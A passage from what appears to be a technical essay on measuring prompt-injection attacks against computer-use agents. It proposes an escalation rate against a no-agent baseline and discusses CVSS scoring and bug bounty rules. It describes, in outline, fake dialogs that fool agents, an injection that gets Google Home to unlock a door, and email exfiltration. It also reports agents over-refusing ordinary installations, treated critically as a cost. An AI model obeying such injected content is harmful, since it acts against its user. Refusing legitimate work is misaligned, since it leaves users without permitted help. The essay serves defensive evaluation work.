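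The agent's stored sign-ins should stay on the machine during the baseline. If the program can steal them and get into the user's online accounts, it doesn't need an on-screen message to do so. The tester also has to decide whether a user is present to answer permission requests. A user might allow a new Mac program to record the screen, so a baseline without one could again exaggerate what the agent adds.

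The attack and the baseline need the same number of attempts. If any success in three independent runs counts, an attack that works 20% of the time scores about 49%. Comparing that score with a baseline that was run only once would be unfair.

For each case $i$ of $n$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the attacker reached the outcome with the agent and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the program reached it in the baseline. The attack success rate and the escalation rate $E$ are then:

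$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{i} s_i(1-b_i)}{\sum_{i}(1-b_i)}$$

The escalation rate is the number of outcomes the program reached only with the agent, divided by the number it couldn't reach alone. If the program could reach every outcome alone, the rate is undefined. When the program alone succeeds only some of the time, the tester can instead report the difference between its success rates with and without the agent.

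### Checking whether the attack crossed a boundary

A failed baseline doesn't prove that the attacker lacked a permission, because the program may just have been badly written. The tester should also identify the rule that should have stopped the program. *Conflux* (2026), which proposes a defense against privilege escalation in agents, offers a precise test: an action is an escalation if someone who influenced it had no right to take it, whether or not that influence counts as a prompt injection.

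Ji and colleagues instead define escalation as any action that the user's task doesn't require. The program that gets an agent to delete the user's tax records causes an escalation by this definition, but not by the test in *Conflux*, because the program already had the right to delete the files. Ji's definition is useful for finding agents that exceed their instructions, but the *Conflux* test is better for measuring what the attacker gained.

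The term "privilege escalation" is also confusing. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers use it both for getting a model past its refusals and for getting an agent to misuse permissions it already has. Malware that gets an agent past a refusal may still gain no permissions itself, so evaluators who use the term should specify which meaning they intend.

### Counting refusals of legitimate software

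An agent that refused to install anything would do very well against fake installation dialogs. In tests from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, a small open agent combined with a defense called MirrorGuard reduced successful attacks to 16%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

Kang and colleagues found a similar drawback in training. When they replaced examples of agents working safely around a hazard with more examples of refusals, the new agent avoided about as many attacks as before (66.7% compared with 66.3%) but completed only 43.2% of ordinary desktop tasks, down from 49.7%. They acknowledge that their avoidance figure includes agents that continued safely, agents that refused, and agents that simply failed, without separating them. Their training method scores the hazardous tasks more sensibly. It multiplies a score for completing the task by a score for avoiding the hazard,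 so an agent gets full credit only if it does both.

An evaluation of on-screen injection should include legitimate installers that request permissions and settings changes, and report how often the agent wrongly refuses them. It shouldn't use identical screenshots for the legitimate and malicious cases unless the agent has some other way to tell them apart, such as checking which program owns the window. Otherwise the agent can only accept both or refuse both.

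The agent could also ask the user for approval, and the results should list that outcome in its own column. Liao and colleagues found that 7.6% of attacks on OpenAI's Operator succeeded when they counted an attack as unsuccessful if Operator stopped for approval during the harmful task. The rate was 30.9% when they simulated an inattentive user who approved everything. Evaluations should report both figures because real users fall somewhere in between.

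### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tester runs 100 attacks on a computer-use agent. In 60 of them, the attacker's program has the full rights of the user's account, and in the other 40 it is a sandboxed app. The tester then runs a baseline for all 100.

| Attacker's starting rights | Cases | Successes with the agent | Successes without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rights of the user's account | 60 | 36 (60%) | 60 |
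| Sandboxed app | 40 | 14 (35%) | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 50 (50%) | 60 |

Evaluations should report sandboxed cases separately, because only in those did the program need the agent to carry out the attack. The attack succeeded in 14 of the 40 sandboxed cases, an escalation rate of 35%. It also succeeded in 36 of the other 60 cases (60%), but there the attacker could have acted more reliably without the agent. Counting all the cases equally would combine these results into a single 50% rate, and a benchmark that excluded local programs would measure none of them.

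The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. The same agent would score 55% with 80 full-rights programs and 20 sandboxed apps, and 40% with the numbers reversed. The escalation rate would be 35% for both mixes.

The choice of measure can also change which agent looks safer. Suppose the developer tries two updates. Update A makes the agent more skeptical of system dialogs in the full-rights cases. Update B makes the agent recheck the screen before each click, which mostly helps in the sandboxed cases.

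| Version | Successes in 60 full-rights cases | Successes in 40 sandboxed cases | Overall rate | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 14 | 50% | 35% |
| Update A | 18 | 14 | 32% | 35% |
| Update B | 36 | 4 | 40% | 10% |

Update A has the lower overall rate, but Update B reduces what these attackers can gain by much more. Update A could still be useful if similar dialogs might appear on web pages. The developer would also need to know how each version treats legitimate software, because many users might turn Update B off if it wrongly refused 20 of 50 ordinary installations.

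Evaluations still need the baseline even if they sort cases by starting rights. Suppose that in five of the full-rights cases, the program failed on its own to change a setting that only an administrator could change, but the original agent, which had administrator rights, changed it in three. The escalation rate would then be 17 of 45, or 38%.

Small groups also make the measured success rate very uncertain. With 14 successes in 40 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50%, so a tester couldn't confidently tell this agent from one with a true rate of 45%.

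### How CVSS treats the attacker's existing rights

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security organization FIRST maintains for rating the severity of software flaws, already accounts for an attacker's existing privileges. Its *User Guide* for version 3.1 tells analysts to compare the attacker's privileges before and after an attack and to score the change. If malware has the user's full privileges before it fools an agent and the same privileges afterward, analysts have no change to score.

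The guide also covers attacks that work only when software is set up in a particular way. Analysts should assume that setup if it is reasonable. For a computer-use agent, this suggests testing with permissions that users commonly grant. Letting the agent open the user's documents is reasonable, but granting it every available permission may not be.

Version 4.0 records more of the relevant detail. Its "Privileges Required" entry refers to the privileges an attacker needs before attempting the attack (Rapid7, 2023). It also has separate ratings for the effects on the vulnerable system and on subsequent systems, meaning others that the attack goes on to affect (Sophos, *Prioritizing patching*). For the phone attack that ran commands on the user's computer, an analyst could treat the agent as the vulnerable system and record the damage to the rest of the computer separately.

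These ratings replaced an entry called Scope, which indicated whether an attack crossed a security boundary, for example by escaping a sandbox. According to Finite State's *All you need is exploit maturity*, Scope was widely disliked and hard to determine in most cases.

Analysts can disagree about the same flaw, as records from NIST, the US standards agency, show. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software* (2022), HCL marked one of its flaws as crossing a boundary, but NIST's analysts did not accept this because HCL hadn't identified the boundary. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Intel Corporation* (2026), Intel said an attacker needed high privileges to exploit one flaw, while NIST said low privileges were enough. Reports on agents can avoid some of these disputes by naming the exact permission required or boundary crossed.

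CVSS can't replace an escalation rate. It has only three levels for the privileges an attacker needs, and a sandboxed game and ordinary malware could easily end up in the same one. It also doesn't measure how often a false message will deceive a model. But it does rate how serious the consequences are. An escalation rate doesn't, so reading a phone's build number and emptying a bank account would each count as one success.

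### What bug bounties pay for

Bounty programs decide whether each report deserves a reward, so they can reject redundant attacks more readily than a benchmark can. Google (2023) excluded reports of people using an AI product to do something harmful that is "already possible with other tools". Its examples are of people misusing the AI themselves, such as by asking it a harmful question whose answer is already online. But the reasoning, which resembles Raymond Chen's rule about new abilities, would also count against reports of redundant attacks by malware.

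Google later made clear that it will pay for attacks that make an AI act against its user. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists qualifying attacks, including an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another attack that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. Without the AI, the attacker would normally have no right to do either.

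Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* include a category between a vulnerability and a worthless report, called an abuse risk. A security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, while an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature and calls for better safeguards. An agent that obeys false dialogs from a program with the user's full rights seems closer to an abuse risk, because the developer has no loophole to close but may still want to make the agent harder to fool.
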